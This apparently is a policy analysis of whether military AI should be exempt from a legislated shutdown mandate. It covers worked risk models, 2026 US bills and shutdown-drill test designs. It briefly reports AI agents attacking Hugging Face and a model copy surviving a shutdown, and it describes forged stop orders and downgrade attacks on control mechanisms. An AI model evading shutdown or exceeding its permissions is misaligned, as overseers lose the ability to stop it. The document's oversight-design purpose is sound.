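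AI models also become obsolete faster than submarines. A submarine serves for decades, so negotiators can take several years to reach an agreement. Developers replace AI models within months, so if each model needed a newly negotiated exemption, it would be obsolete before negotiators agreed on one.

### Five cases near the boundary

The table shows how each test applies to five systems under three assumptions. The purpose test uses the word "exclusively" and applies to each copy, the supplier test exempts companies with only military or intelligence customers, and the network test exempts only classified networks.

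| System | User | Purpose | Supplier | Network | Is there a case for a waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on a classified network | Exempt | Exempt, but the public copies are not | Covered | Exempt | Yes, from any switch that an outsider controls |
| Contractor's logistics tool, run on a commercial cloud | Unclear: the contractor runs it for the army | Exempt if it serves only the army | Exempt if the contractor has no civilian customers | Covered | Weak, if staff can manage without it for a while |
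| Cyber-defence agent guarding civilian and military networks | Depends on who runs it | Covered | Depends on the company's other customers | Split between the two networks | Yes, for the military part |
| Military model later sold commercially | The sold copies are covered | The sold copies are covered | The company loses its exemption | Covered outside the classified network | No, and any earlier waiver should end for the sold copies |
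| Laboratory's unreleased model lent to an intelligence agency | The agency's use is exempt | The agency's copy is exempt if it has no other use | Covered if the laboratory has public products | Exempt only if the agency runs it on a classified network | Possibly, but the public could not check the reasons |

The commercial model on a classified network is the simplest case, as long as the law treats each copy separately. A supplier test handles this case badly, since it would cover the classified copy because the developer also sells to the public, but exempt an identical copy from a company that sells only to the army.

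Exempting the logistics tool would not protect it from an order to stop a commercial model it relies on. To keep the tool running, the army would need its own copy of the model or a backup from another developer.

The cyber-defence agent is the hardest to classify because one program protects both military and civilian networks. If a regulator orders the civilian part to stop, the military network may lose its protection too. But if the whole agent were exempt, hospitals or utilities would rely on software that no civilian authority could order the operator to stop. A mandate could require separate copies for the two networks and exempt the military copy only if the operator can stop the civilian copy without stopping the military one.

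A military model that goes on public sale may have no stop function that suits civilian customers. Recital 24 makes whoever uses it for civilian purposes responsible for compliance, but a small buyer may be unable to redesign the model or the software around it. A US drafter could instead require the seller to add and test a shutdown capability before the first civilian sale. Under the supplier test, one civilian customer could end the exemption for all of the company's military work. Defence companies would then have a reason to avoid selling useful products to civilians, or to sell them through a separate company.

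The laboratory's unreleased model could escape coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act even though the Act has no intelligence exemption. If the agency used the model through the laboratory's servers, the laboratory would be making it available to a third party, which is one part of the test for coverage. But the loan would bring in no revenue, so the model would fail the revenue test unless it counted as the same technology as a product already on sale. The laboratory might also argue that the agency's use was non-commercial. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue test for any model that exceeds the computing threshold and is made available to an outsider by its developer.

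## Estimating how much an exemption takes from a mandate

An exemption that covers 30% of the risk from AI could reduce a shutdown mandate's value by more or less than 30%. The loss is smaller if armed forces can already stop their own systems, and larger if the exempt systems are unusually dangerous or if developers move civilian work into the exempt category. There is too little public information about military AI to calculate the loss, but it is possible to identify the facts that would determine it.

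### What an exempt system can still do

Most simply, an exemption leaves in place whatever risk the switch would have removed, but there is very little evidence of how large that risk is. The Pentagon uses AI so widely that an exemption could cover a lot of activity, but the number of users doesn't show how dangerous that activity is. A single agent with administrator rights on a military network may pose more risk than thousands of people using AI to summarise documents.

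Exempt systems may also be more dangerous than civilian ones, because they refuse fewer requests and have access to more sensitive networks. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules and weaker real-time safeguards than it gave commercial customers, which is some evidence that exempt systems refuse less. But fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more accidents. Military users have security clearances, the Pentagon tests each model before approving it, and a model on an isolated network has fewer ways to reach outside systems. Whether military AI fails more often than civilian AI is still disputed.

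The exemption gives developers a reason to move work into it. A laboratory with an experimental hacking model, for example, might gain a lot from developing it under a defence contract, since it would avoid the mandate's reports and drills. Developers that move need clearances and security reviews and lose civilian customers, so products with a large public market will mostly stay where they are. The work most likely to move is early research on dangerous capabilities, which is also the work a regulator would most want to cover. This argument rests on incentives, and there is no documented case of an AI developer moving work to use the exemption.

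A failure in an exempt system can also spread to civilian ones. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, reached companies around the world, including the shipping group Maersk. OpenAI's AI agents also crossed a boundary when they attacked Hugging Face. NotPetya was not AI and OpenAI's agents were not military, so the evidence for this danger is indirect. If an exempt model did fail this way, a regulator could shut down every civilian copy while the exempt copy went on damaging hospitals.

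### Rival states and sites that nobody can inspect

Rival states can claim the same exemption. This matters little for a national mandate, but it could ruin an international agreement that depends on inspection.

Suppose two countries agree that each must be able to halt its most powerful AI systems, and that inspectors may check. Each country has 20 large data centres and may exempt two from inspection by declaring them military. The inspectors visit the other 18 and find that every kill switch works. They have covered 90% of the sites, but a government that wanted to hide a forbidden system would have put it in one of the two exempt ones. Inspectors who chose 18 of the 20 sites at random would have a 90% chance of visiting the one with the hidden system, but that chance falls to zero when the government chooses which sites to exempt.

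The inspectors' good results would therefore reassure neither country. Each might assume that the other's closed sites held something dangerous, and build more of its own in response.

Similar exemptions are already common. Cheverton notes that the United Nations' resolutions on AI exclude military use, and that observers expect any British AI law to have some exemption for national security. This shows that states want such exemptions, but not that they copy one another. A government with something to hide would probably claim an exemption whatever its rivals did. An American exemption would do more damage in negotiations than by setting an example, because American diplomats could hardly demand access to Chinese military sites while refusing access to their own.

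### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AI carries 100 units of risk, which could be measured in expected deaths or expected damage. Civilian systems account for 70 units and military systems for 30. Suppose also that a kill switch removes 60% of the risk from the systems it covers.

| Case | Calculation | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate covers everything | 60% of 100 | 60 |
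| Military systems are exempt | 60% of 70 | 42 |
| 15 units of civilian work also move into the exemption | 60% of 55 | 33 |
| The exempt systems then get their own stop control, which removes 40% | 33 + 40% of 45 | 51 |
| The mandate covers everything, but the switch on military systems adds 10 units of risk from enemy use | 60 − 10 | 50 |

The exemption alone removes 18 of the 60 units, or 30% of the mandate's benefit. When civilian work moves to the exempt systems, the loss rises to 27 units, or 45%. Giving those systems their own stop control recovers 18 of the 27.

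Once the risk of an enemy capturing the switch is included, full coverage removes 50 units of risk, while an exemption combined with a military stop control removes 51. The one-unit difference is not meaningful because the inputs are invented. It also depends on the assumption that an enemy cannot exploit the military's own control. If that control added two units of risk, the combination would remove only 49 units, less than full coverage.

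### What decides the comparison

A short formula shows which inputs matter. Let *E* be the risk in the exempt category, including any work that has moved there. Let *s* be the share of risk that the mandated switch removes, *k* the share that the military's own control removes, and *h* the extra risk from enemy use of the mandated switch. Full coverage is better when:

*E* × (*s* − *k*) > *h*

In the example, 45 × (0.6 − 0.4) is 9, just below the 10 units of enemy risk. The next table changes one input at a time from a starting case that includes the 15 units of work that moved, the military's own control and the enemy risk.

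| Change | Full coverage removes | Exemption removes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 51 | Exemption, by 1 |
| Exempt systems have no stop control | 50 | 33 | Full coverage, by 17 |
| The military's control is as good as the mandated switch | 50 | 60 | Exemption, by 10 |
| No civilian work moves | 50 | 54 | Exemption, by 4 |
| Enemy use adds 5 units | 55 | 51 | Full coverage, by 4 |
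| Enemy use adds 20 units | 40 | 51 | Exemption, by 11 |
| The mandated switch removes 80% | 70 | 62 | Full coverage, by 8 |
| Military systems carry 50 of the 100 units | 50 | 47 | Full coverage, by 3 |

The quality of the military's own stop control makes the biggest difference in the table. If the military has no such control, full coverage is better unless enemy use of the switch adds more than 27 units of risk. If its control works as well as the mandated switch, an exemption takes nothing from the mandate, and any risk from enemy use makes the exemption the better choice. A legislator considering an exemption should therefore ask for the results of military shutdown drills, because a statement that commanders can switch their systems off doesn't show whether the exemption would take 40% from the mandate or nothing.

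A good military control also reduces the harm done when civilian work moves into the exempt category. Moving the 15 units reduces the mandate's benefit by 9 units if the exempt category has no stop control, but by only 3 if it has one that removes 40%.

The example so far assumes that an exemption leaves the total risk unchanged, but a developer that no longer has to report incidents may also relax other safeguards. Suppose this raises the risk in the exempt category by a third, from 45 units to 60. The military's control removes 40% of that, leaving 36 units. Adding the 22 that remain from civilian systems gives a total of 58, compared with 50 under full coverage with enemy use, so a fairly modest loss of caution is enough to reverse the result.

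### The uncounted emissions of armed forces

Climate policy offers a precedent for exempting a whole military sector from a reporting rule. The drafters of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to focus on cutting greenhouse-gas emissions, originally intended to count those of armed forces. According to Scientific American, the United States pushed successfully to exempt them. The 2015 Paris Agreement removed the exemption but left reporting voluntary. Some armed forces say that publishing their fuel use could give adversaries insight into their operations, according to Context's *Carbon bootprint*. This resembles the secrecy argument for exempting military AI.

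Nearly three decades after Kyoto, nobody knows how much the world's armed forces emit. In 2022 the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a research group, and Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British membership organisation, estimated that everyday military activity causes about 5.5% of the world's emissions, not counting the effects of war. This is still the usual estimate, and CEOBS's *Militaries and conflict* (2026) uses it. The two groups put the range at 3.3% to 7.0%, and the gap between those figures is larger than the emissions of global shipping, which are about 3% of the total.

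Other estimates fall outside that range. Krone's *Globales Wettrüsten heizt die Klimakrise an* reports that the anti-globalisation group Attac calculated 4.3 billion tonnes for 2025, or about 8%. Rising military budgets may explain part of the difference. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Military spending surge is critical threat to climate* estimates that every extra $100 billion of spending adds about 32 million tonnes, and possibly as much as 59 million. NATO's European members and Canada raised their spending by $139 billion in 2025, which could have added 44 to 82 million tonnes.

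Most of these figures come from groups that want armed forces to disclose more or spend less, which is a reason for caution. It is also a result of the exemption, because without official data, critics have to make the estimates. A defence ministry can then dismiss those estimates without publishing anything better.

The official data are poor even where they exist. Scientists for Global Responsibility (2025) found that:

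- 32 of 70 leading nations published no military data for 2022
- figures sent to the UN for direct emissions would have to rise by 95% on average to match what five governments published elsewhere
- in Norway, the UN figures covered less than 10% of the armed forces' full carbon footprint, which includes their suppliers

The last finding rests mainly on data from one country, because few armed forces publish enough to repeat the calculation. The second finding is striking because these governments had better figures and did not give them to the UN.

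Alexander's *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse* finds that the three largest military spenders leave the biggest gaps in emissions reporting. The United States filed no emissions inventory in 2025. China's latest inventory covers 2021 and lists military emissions as "not occurring". Russia reported 40 million tonnes for 2020, 15 million for 2022 and 42 million for 2023. The 2022 drop probably arises because Russia's figure combines military emissions with those of other government agencies, since its armed forces are unlikely to have used less fuel in the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A change in other agencies' emissions can therefore hide a change in the military's.

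This is consistent with mutual secrecy between rivals, but it does not prove that one country's silence caused another's. China had no formal duty to report, and the United States is leaving the whole UN climate system. The New Arab's *COP31* reports that President Trump ordered that exit in January 2026.

### What partial climate targets leave out

Under an AI exemption, a military stop control would be roughly like the emissions targets that some armed forces have set for themselves. Parkinson (2026), in *Military climate action swamped by spending rises*, examined 26 nations and found that nine had targets for the period up to 2035. Only four of these covered all core emissions, which come from the fuel that armed forces burn and the electricity they buy. Germany's targets covered 50% of core emissions, Britain's 42% and France's 17%. Countries most often left out combat aircraft, warships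 and armoured vehicles.

These omissions make a target sound stronger than it is. A 30% cut in 42% of a country's military emissions reduces the total by less than 13%. If a defence ministry tested a kill switch only on its office software, the test would be misleading in the same way.

Britain also provides the nearest thing to evidence that activity moves into an uncounted category. It beat its target for emissions from military bases, partly by closing some of them. It is now building facilities to replace some of the old ones, and construction emissions do not count towards the target. Parkinson calls this "a serious loophole". He also reports that the arms industry has lobbied for and won major exemptions from climate measures, including in the European Union.

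An armed force can also abandon a control that no law requires. The US Army, Navy and Air Force each published a climate strategy under President Biden, and the Trump administration dropped all three in 2025. The equivalent in the worked example would be the military's stop control falling from 40% to zero after Congress had agreed to the exemption.

Attempts to close the gap have had little success. CEOBS's *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025) reports that the European Parliament urged member states in 2023 to include military emissions in their net-zero targets. By October 2026, no government had explicitly committed to cutting military emissions in its national climate plan under the Paris Agreement, and CEOBS's *Military emissions* describes reporting as worsening.

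The emissions precedent is strong evidence that an exempt sector can go unmeasured for decades, but nobody has the data to tell whether the exemption made armed forces emit more. Measurement could be harder still for AI. Researchers can roughly estimate emissions from military budgets, but they can learn little from them about how many copies of a model an army runs or what those copies can do.

### The case for accepting an exemption

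A mandate with an exemption may still provide most of the benefit of full coverage. In the example, it removes 42 of the 60 units that full coverage would, as long as civilian work stays where it is. It also covers the hospitals, banks and utilities on which most people depend. Some of its benefit may reach the exempt systems, because many of them are versions of commercial models.

The political argument for an exemption is that a mandate without one might not pass, and a bill that fails removes no risk. Suppose full coverage has a 20% chance of becoming law. Its expected benefit is then 20% of 60 units, or 12. A bill with an exemption, worth 42 units if passed, has a higher expected benefit if its chance of passing is above 29%. If 15 units of civilian work would move into the exempt category, the bill is worth only 33 units and its chance of passing must be above 36%. The exemption is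 therefore worth offering if it wins over a large group of opponents, but not if it wins only a few votes.

The historical evidence for such a bargain is mixed. The United States won its exemption at Kyoto but never ratified the protocol, though without the exemption there might have been no protocol at all. The EU passed an AI Act that exempts military systems, but this is weak evidence that the exemption won the votes, because the EU's treaties already leave national security to the member states.

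An exemption probably would not remove the main obstacle in Washington, which is President Trump's preference for self-regulation. That preference would count just as much against a mandate that covered only civilian systems. An exemption would help more with members of Congress who support a mandate but worry about the Pentagon. Sponsors should find out how many such members there are, and get firm promises of their votes, before offering an exemption, because it can be hard to remove later. The military exemption granted at Kyoto lasted 18 years before a new climate agreement removed it, and even then armed forces did not have to report their emissions.

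## Alternatives to a blanket exemption

Exempting military AI weakens a shutdown mandate least when the armed forces can reliably stop their own systems. A legislature can therefore make that ability a condition of the exemption, or write a rule that suits military systems better. The table compares five designs, which a drafter could use alone or together.

| Design | Who holds the switch | What an enemy gains by capturing it | Who can check it |
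|---|---|---|---|
| Military switch built to the civilian standard | A commander | A shutdown of every system the switch covers | Military testers, or civilian inspectors with clearances |
| Joint approval | A commander and a civilian official | Little from one key, if a stop needs both | Each office, from its own records |
| Authorisation that expires | Whoever renews it | With the key, power to keep a system running; by cutting the link, a shutdown | Anyone who can withhold renewal from a test copy |
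| Fallback to an older model or manual work | The unit that uses the system | Slower or poorer work instead of a full stop | Inspectors who watch the unit work without the system |
| Time-limited waiver | Nobody new; the Secretary of Defense decides what to exempt | Nothing new, since a waiver adds no switch | Legislators, from reports that the Pentagon writes |

### Which of the 2026 bills require a means of deactivation

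In 2026 members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI. Some would require a way to switch a system off, while others would only require a person to approve the use of force. Approval comes before an attack and does not give anyone a way to stop one that has begun. An approval requirement also would not cover AI that uses no force, such as a planning assistant.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, goes furthest. For each "high-consequence" use of AI, it would require a named person or chain of people with the "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it. Requiring "practical ability" is valuable because an inspector can ask for a demonstration.

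The bill's coverage is less clear. Its definition of a high-consequence use mentions cyber operations, urgent decision support and critical logistics. But the list of categories that the Secretary of Defense must designate omits decision support and logistics, and includes cyber operations only if they are likely to affect systems outside the Pentagon. A cyber-defence agent that works only on the Pentagon's network could therefore fall outside the rule. The summary from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), lists "cyber" without this limit.

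Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (the HALO Act, S. 4697) would apply its deactivation rules only to weapons that use AI to choose, recommend or attack targets. Operators would need clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". The bill would also bar drones that lose communications from attacking targets that no operator had selected, restoring a rule the Pentagon dropped from Directive 3000.09 in 2023.

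The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar requirements in its version of the annual defence bill (S. 4784). According to the Arms Control Association, systems would need ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. "Fail-safe" seems to mean handing control back to a person, which doesn't help if jamming has cut that person off. The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707), from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill would require certain AI capabilities, as well as autonomous weapons, to undergo a review before prototyping (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

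The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113), from Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, is mainly about human approval. It would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". A one-page summary from Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act*, lists this ban with two others, on using AI to launch nuclear weapons and on using it for domestic mass surveillance. The bill requires a means of deactivation only indirectly, by making other uses of AI in autonomous weapons follow the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Because the bill names that version, a later Pentagon revision could not weaken the rule.

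A bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, also focuses on approval. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), any intentionally lethal use would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and for five years commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt.

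| Bill | Means of deactivation | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Required for high-consequence uses | Apparently still in committee |
| HALO Act | Required for weapons | Apparently still in committee |
| Senate defence bill | Required, according to the Arms Control Association | Blocked in July; final compromise not yet published |
| AI Guardrails Act | Required only through Directive 3000.09 | Apparently still in committee |
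| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | None reported; requires human oversight or approval | Apparently still in committee |

The defence bill is the most likely of these to become law, since Congress passes one every year. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the committee's version a week earlier. They objected to the war in Iran, so the vote is poor evidence of senators' views on AI rules. Mark Kelly of Arizona voted against the bill in committee even though it contained his own provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

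Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that staff of the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise. In early December, Eastland expected them to release the text within days. She notes that the White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage. It has a reason to do so here, since Kelly's provision would, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, effectively override President Trump's order to revise Directive 3000.09. Anyone drafting a mandate should check whether the compromise text still includes the termination requirement.

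If Congress does not pass a defence bill by 3 January, both versions expire and the new Democratic majority starts again. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so similar language would probably return.

### A military switch built to the civilian standard

The simplest alternative is to keep the mandate's technical requirements and change who gives the order. A commander would need the same four abilities that the AI Kill Switch Act requires of a civilian developer, and the supplier would have no access. This would address the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers, but an enemy who captured the switch could still stop everything it covers. Requiring several independent keyholders would reduce that risk.

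The HALO Act offers a way to check such a switch. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions, would approve test plans and keep a central record of failures. The bill also calls for quarterly cyber tests and guidance on red-team assessments. The Senate defence bill would give the same office similar work. But the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so a bill that relies on the office should also fund it.

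A commander may still refuse to use the switch on a system the unit relies on. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a suspicious test could continue, even though they would have lost only the test by stopping it. A commander has much more to lose by shutting down a system in the middle of a battle.

As a partial alternative, Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to write down, before a high-consequence system enters service, how operators can deactivate it and "the circumstances requiring such actions". For example, a unit might decide in advance to suspend a targeting tool after two confirmed misidentifications in a day. The commander could still ignore the rule, but would have to explain why.

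### Joint approval by a commander and a civilian

Bringing in a civilian official makes the decision depend less on one commander's interests, but the effect depends on whether a stop needs both people or either one. Suppose the commander fails to approve 30% of justified stops and the civilian fails to approve 10%, perhaps because nobody can reach them. Suppose also that each has a 2% chance a year of losing a key to an enemy, and that all these events are independent.

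| Rule | Justified stops that go ahead | Chance per year that an enemy can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 63% | 0.04% |
| Either can order a stop | 97% | 4% |

Requiring both the commander and a civilian official to approve a shutdown protects well against an enemy, but it gives the commander a veto, which defeats much of the purpose of including a civilian. A compromise is to let either official order a short pause and require both to extend it. That could work for a planning assistant on a server, but it is useless for a munition that will hit its target in 20 seconds.

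None of the 2026 bills would set up a joint stop, but the HALO Act would require two civilian Under Secretaries of Defense and a military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve a weapon jointly before development and again before it entered service. A drafter could let any one of these officials suspend the approval and require all three to restore it. They all work in the Pentagon, though, so they might share a commander's reluctance to stop a weapon. An official from another department would be more independent, but would know less about the operation and meet more resistance.

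### Authorisations that expire

An authorisation with an end date lapses unless someone renews it. A commander who wants to keep using a system therefore has to justify renewal, whereas an ordinary kill switch requires someone to justify turning the system off. This makes expiry the best of the five designs for overcoming reluctance to shut a system down, provided that renewal does not become a formality.

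Gillibrand's bill would require Congress to approve by name each autonomous weapon or category of weapon outside a short list of exceptions, and each approval would expire after three years. To renew it, the Secretary would have to certify that the system had stayed within its approved limits. Software can change a lot in three years, and the HALO Act handles this better by requiring a new review whenever a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change materially. A good rule would end the authorisation on a fixed date or when such a change occurs, whichever comes first.

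When an approval lapses, further use of the system becomes unlawful, but the system can still run. Stopping it requires a technical limit, such as a licence that the software checks before it runs. As with licences for AI chips, a longer licence makes blocked renewals less disruptive but lets a faulty system run for longer, so the system would still need an ordinary kill switch for emergencies.

### Falling back to an older model or to manual work

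Commanders will stop a system more readily if they have something to replace it. Gillibrand's bill would make fallback and "mission-continuity measures" a condition of approving high-consequence AI, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act only requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider them. A fallback also makes the switch less useful to an enemy, because triggering it would slow a headquarters down without stopping its work.

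The drawback is that a unit can return to manual work only if it keeps enough trained people, which gives up part of what the automation saved. The Army agent, for example, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. If commanders reduced the staff in the same proportion, the remaining people could do only 15% of the work by hand.

An older model is cheaper to keep, but it may share the fault that prompted the stop, especially if the same developer trained both. An enemy who knows the older model's weaknesses might also trigger the fallback on purpose. Attackers have long done this to encrypted connections, forcing them to use an older, weaker protocol in what engineers call a downgrade attack. A model from another supplier avoids some of these problems, but a munition in flight usually has nothing to fall back to.

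### A waiver reported to legislators

The AI Guardrails Act's waiver is the most precise exemption in the 2026 bills. The Secretary of Defense, who could not delegate the decision, could waive the rules on autonomous weapons for one system for up to a year. The Secretary would have to certify two things to the congressional defence committees:

- that extraordinary national-security circumstances require the waiver
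- that the weapon is no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained operators are to make errors in equivalent work

The comparison with human operators is sensible, but it requires a lot of evidence. If operators err 2% of the time, testers would need 149 trials in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the weapon errs no more often than they do. Testers would also need a documented human error rate for the same conditions, which the Pentagon may not have.

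Congress would learn of a waiver within five days after the Secretary issued it for development or field use, so the weapon might already be in action. The notice would describe where and for how long the Pentagon intended to use the weapon, how it had performed in tests, and how operators could deactivate it. The bill doesn't limit renewals, so a one-year waiver could become permanent. A drafter could allow one renewal and then require a vote.

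A more serious flaw is that the waiver also covers the duty to follow Directive 3000.09, because the bill puts that duty in the same paragraph as the rule on human judgement and lets the Secretary waive the whole paragraph. The notice must describe deactivation procedures, but the waiver section sets no standard for them. The Pentagon's existing urgent waiver lets a weapon skip senior review but keeps the duty to provide a means of deactivation. Congress should keep that duty in the bill's waiver too, since a commander is most likely to need to stop a weapon that has had less scrutiny.

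The Guardrails Act and Gillibrand's bill differ in what happens if Congress does not act. Under a Guardrails Act waiver, the weapon goes ahead unless Congress passes a law against it, which the President could veto. Under Gillibrand's bill, a weapon outside the exceptions stays out of service unless Congress approves it. To speed up approval, the bill would limit committees to 20 days and Senate debate to 10 hours. Requiring approval gives legislators much more power, but it could be too slow in a war.

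For other high-consequence AI, Gillibrand's bill relies on notice to Congress. The Pentagon would normally have to give notice 15 days before it first deployed a category of system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because the notice covers a category, the Pentagon might not have to report a second, more dangerous targeting tool. A separate rule would require suppliers to tell the Pentagon about stolen model weights within 72 hours and about newly discovered dangerous behaviour within seven days. The Pentagon would then have a week to tell Congress. This would give legislators some evidence that originated outside the chain of command.

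### Secrecy at home and suspicion abroad

All five designs depend on someone checking the Pentagon's claims, and classification limits who can do this. Legislators who read a secret report cannot discuss it in public or show it to an outside engineer. The Guardrails Act requires an unclassified notice but lets the Secretary decide what goes into a classified annex. Gillibrand's bill is more secretive in cases where Congress has to vote. It would put the military justification, the legal opinion and the risk-reduction plan in a classified annex, so the public could not judge the reasons for approving a weapon.

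A law could require that, at a minimum, the public be told how many systems have waivers, when each waiver ends, and how many systems passed or failed their last shutdown test. None of this information would reveal how a weapon works. Protecting insiders would also help. MeriTalk reports that the HALO Act includes confidential and anonymous channels for personnel to report misuse or safety concerns.

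Rival states are harder to reassure. China has no way to confirm that an American commander's switch works, that the commander would use it, or that no other copy of the model is running. A demonstration for foreign observers might prove that one switch exists, but it could also help them attack it. A national law can still make a country's own forces safer whether or not its rivals trust the switches, but the lack of verification is a strong objection to presenting any of these designs as arms control.

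### An acceptance test

A legislature should require evidence that the system can be stopped in realistic conditions, whichever design it chooses. The test below works for hosted systems and, with unarmed munitions, for weapons. The Pentagon should write down the limits before testing begins, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Test | What the testers do | What failure looks like |
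|---|---|---|
| Drill under jamming | Block the link that carries the stop order while the system does realistic work | The system runs past its preset limit, or stops at once although its design requires it to continue |
| Time to stop | Measure the time from the first alert to the order, and from the order to the system's last action | Either time exceeds its limit, or the logs do not show when the last action happened |
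| Forged order | Send unsigned orders, altered orders and a copy of an old genuine order | The system obeys any of them, or rejects the genuine order that follows |
| Copies and backups | Compare the list of copies with what is running after the stop, then restart servers and restore backups | A copy missing from the list turns up, or a restored copy starts work without permission |
| Outside review | Let someone outside the chain of command choose the date, watch the drill and read the original logs | The commander chooses the date or edits the findings, or the reviewer cannot report to legislators |

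OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to end a flagged run in September 2026, so testers should measure how long the decision takes as well as the cut-off. They should also check for copies of the model, because the company overlooked one version in its July shutdown.

The test for each design needs an extra step. For joint approval, testers should make one official unreachable. For an expiring authorisation, they should withhold renewal and see when the system stops. For a fallback, the unit should work without the system for a full day, because an hour would not reveal a shortage of trained staff. A waived system should be tested the same way before each renewal of its waiver.

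A few successful drills are weak evidence that a kill switch is reliable. Even if ten out of ten succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. The Pentagon could run most of these drills automatically on test copies and hold full exercises on a few unannounced dates.

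The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could run the drills, but that office is part of the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office would be a more independent reviewer because it reports to Congress, and it has already examined how the Pentagon applies its AI principles. The law should also set a consequence for failing a drill. A planning assistant, for example, could lose its authorisation until it passes a retest. If withdrawing a system would leave troops exposed, as with a ship's missile defences, the Secretary could keep it in service under a short waiver that states which test it failed and when it must be repaired.
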